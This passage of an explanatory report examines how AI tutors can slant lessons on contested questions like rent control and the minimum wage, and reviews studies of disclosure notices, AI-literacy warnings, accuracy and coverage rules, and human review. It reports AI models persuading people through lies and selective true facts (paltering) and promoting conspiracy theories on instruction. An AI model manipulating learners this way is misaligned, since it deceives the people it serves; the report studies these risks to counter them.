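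Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the statement of intent. The label had practically no effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 3.7 points in either direction. It also gave people little new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the statement of intent argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, which fits the idea of persuasion knowledge.

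Half the shift remained even though people had read exactly what the chatbot would try to do. The notice might also become less effective over time, because a student who opens the same tutor every evening will soon stop reading it. People who saw the instructions thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it, which gives a sponsor a reason to word the notice vaguely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

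A notice disclosing intent would suit the restaurant chain that tells its homework tutor to play up job losses. The developer of an ordinary tutor has no such intent, so the notice would be false. The developer could still publish the system prompt and the curriculum documents, or the result of an audit, such as "Raters of all political leanings found that this tutor's lessons lean against rent control." It could also list what a lesson leaves out. That is probably the most useful disclosure, because it gives students the missing facts instead of leaving them to guess how much to discount the lesson.

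### Short lessons about AI

A general warning can apply to any tutor, whatever its goals. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, some participants read a paragraph explaining that language models can make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". The AI then usually argued against the participant's view.

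The warning reduced belief change by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In absolute terms, the reduction was 2.1 points out of 100, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the 48% estimate is rough. Some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no significant difference.

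DiGiuseppe and Robison got a less encouraging result from a general notice that language models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. Readers weren't told the direction of the bias, and the notice reduced persuasion significantly less than warnings that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's own party. Perhaps the reassurance about corrections weakened it. The wording that worked for Orchinik and Rand mentioned both manipulation and selective information, and nobody knows whether the sentence about selective information would work without the mention of manipulation.

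Warnings may also fail when the influence is hard to see. Research led by Cornell University, described in Scientific American, suggests that AI autocomplete can change how people think as they write. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Train Yourself as an LLM* that persuasion can persist even when the text is labeled as possibly biased.

One proposed remedy is LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers, and then picks the response that a reward system scores highest. The game also includes examples of stereotypes and emotional appeals. In an experiment, 274 participants either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels.

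Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The money was imaginary, and the researchers measured payments and bookings, not opinions. The hotel task most resembles a lesson because the chatbot influenced people by featuring certain options. Fewer players chose the featured hotel, but the evidence for an effect comes from all three tasks combined.

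Some evidence suggests that warnings also reduce the influence that remains after people stop using the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then without help. People who read a warning about AI errors and biases picked up less of the AI's bias. In the last experiment, though, people who had AI help, warned or not, still made more errors than people who had worked alone. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time also protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. The samples had correct answers that anyone could see, unlike a question about rent control.

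Lessons about AI have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, but also cites a study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

The main drawback of all these warnings is that people may also resist sound explanations. LLMimic players were less likely to give to charity, as well as to the chatbot that had no cause. Some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants strongly held views that most academic economists reject. Of these, 34.4% reversed their position after talking to the chatbot with no warning, compared with 22.1% of those who talked to it after the strongest warning of party bias. That warning also slightly lowered trust in AI, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning had no significant effect on trust.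 A general warning about selective information therefore looks safer for a tutor than one about political enemies.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Changing the tutor's instructions avoids the problem of distrust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against. In another experiment, with 818 people, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when it argued against.

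Some of this improvement came from the model abandoning its task. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it still had 64% of the effect it had without the rule. False claims had fallen from 22.8% of all claims to 5.9%, but the model could still mislead people with true ones by stressing suggestive facts or leaving out context, which is called paltering.

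An accuracy rule would probably do even less in a lesson on a contested question. About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so few good facts supported them. But suppose there are 20 accurate, relevant facts about rent control, ten for a cap and ten against, and the lesson has room for ten. The tutor could follow the rule and still take all ten from one side. The rule also would not have changed the lesson that moved the student from 62 to 47 on the minimum wage.

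The rule is still worth having, because it had no detectable downside when the AI argued against a false theory. It also has to be added deliberately. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, but models from three other companies promoted them in at least 88% of conversations.

Correcting people afterwards also worked well. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points. Another conversation, in which the AI rebutted the false claims, then lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than at the start. A slanted lesson may contain no false claims to rebut, but a follow-up could supply the facts it left out. The researchers measured belief immediately after the correction, so this result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

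### Covering both sides

A coverage rule addresses slant directly by requiring the tutor to include the main facts that each side thinks belong in a fair lesson. Learners' opinions could still change. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those who talked to a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them. Some of the 31% might have changed their answers without any conversation. Even if the chatbot caused all the changes, a change of mind after hearing both sides is much easier to defend than one after a one-sided lesson.

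Balance may make explanations less clear. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that people rarely disliked balanced AI answers on political issues, but praised them less often for clarity and conciseness than the model's default answers. They also complained more often about poor coherence and what they saw as false balance. If less clear explanations teach less, students may learn less of the material from a fairer lesson. A tutor can limit this effect by giving both sides only where the question is open, and teaching the supply and demand diagram as directly as before.

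### Work for the learner

Metacognitive feedback tells learners how they are managing their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested it on people practising fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. After each problem, the feedback described how the person had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. It also suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but did not tell them to ask for less help.

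In the experiment, which had 704 participants, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). On a later test without AI, the group with feedback averaged 67%, compared with 62% for those who had the assistant alone and 65% for those who had practised without AI. The feedback group's advantage over those with the assistant alone was statistically significant only under the one-sided test the researchers had planned, and the group did not clearly outperform those who had practised without AI. A reward for using less help did not improve scores.

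The feedback changed how people worked, but it did not measurably improve their ability to predict their scores or tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so it probably would not correct a fluency illusion. It might still help with slant by drawing a student's attention to what she has left out. For example, a tutor could point out that she has asked four questions about jobs and none about pay. This effect can't be tested with lessons on fractions.

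Asking a student to explain the lesson back, as one mode of Deep3 did, can expose gaps in her understanding of the argument, but not what the argument leaves out. She could explain perfectly why employers cut jobs when the minimum wage is $12 an hour and never think about the workers who got a raise. Repeating a one-sided account might even make it more believable.

Learners may reconsider a view more if they defend it against an AI than if they argue against it while the AI defends it. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people debated an AI, either defending their own view or arguing against it while the AI defended it. Those who defended their own view moved further towards the other side. The suggested explanation is that people have less reason to reconsider what they already think when a chatbot that seems knowledgeable argues for it eloquently. The change didn't spread to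 three other issues, so an exercise on rent control may not affect learners' views on the next topic.

An AI tutor might therefore do better to ask the student for reasons on both sides before explaining anything, and to let her write them without replying. She would then have a list to compare with the lesson. The evidence for this order is indirect, because it comes from participants who were debating politics and had no lesson to check. Writing the list also takes time, and a beginner may know too little to write a useful one. The tutor could instead ask a beginner a simpler question, such as who gains and who loses.

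### Would a human reviewer notice slant?

In the UK trial of LearnLM, 17 experienced teachers supervised the model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes why they changed about a quarter of its messages. In 44.3% of the edits, they adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone. A good teacher would make these changes, but the subject was mathematics, and slant was rarely an issue.

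A reviewer looking for errors would probably approve the original minimum wage lesson. Missing facts are especially hard to spot in a live chat, because the reviewer sees one message at a time and the facts might be in another message. A reviewer who shares the lesson's slant is even less likely to notice it.

Reviewers might even adopt the model's slant. Three of the five tutors interviewed after the trial said that supervising LearnLM had helped them develop as teachers, and one compared it to watching a colleague explain something in a new way. This is a benefit in mathematics, but it could also lead an economics teacher to explain rent control with the model's slant.

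The later safety check had a similar limitation. Tutors systematically reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten, and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The review did not include messages they had approved unchanged, so it would have missed any errors in those.

Auditing the tutor for slant before a school adopts it, and again after each update, is better suited to finding omissions than checking every message live. Live checking offers more protection against a single bad reply, but it requires a teacher to be on hand whenever a pupil studies. Supervision may still cost less than ordinary tutoring, since 82.4% of the LearnLM tutors said its most useful feature was letting them support several students at once. But tutors who are supporting more students have less time to think about what a message leaves out.

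### One turn of the minimum wage lesson

The original explanation dwelt on the 100 lost jobs and ended with a teenager who could not find work. With several remedies applied, the tutor would first ask the student to write down who might gain and who might lose from a $12 minimum wage. After she had done so, it could write:

> In this imaginary town, employers hire 1,000 people at $10 an hour. At $12 they want only 900, while 1,100 people want work, so 200 people can't find jobs. The 900 who have jobs earn 20% more, and total pay rises from $10,000 to $10,800 an hour. The model assumes that many employers compete for staff. Where one employer dominates, a moderate minimum wage can increase employment. Economists disagree about how many jobs are lost in practice. You also can't use the model to decide whether higher pay for some people is worth fewer jobs for others. This short explanation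 may leave out something important. Is anyone on your list missing from it?

The first paragraph applies the coverage rule, using numbers already in the lesson. The second keeps the tutor from presenting a result in a model as a fact about the student's town, and separates the economics from the choice of policy. The last gives a mild warning and refers the student back to her own list.

The student still learns the supply and demand model, but she has more to read, and the exception for a dominant employer may confuse her before she understands the basic case. A teacher might save the exception for the next turn. The extra length could also make her trust the explanation more, as it did for Steyvers and colleagues' participants.

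Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage could still object that the first paragraph ends with the rise in total pay. Ending with the 200 people who can't find work would favor the opposing side instead. The tutor has to put one of these facts last, but it could vary the order between students, and an auditor could check whether the order affects their opinions.
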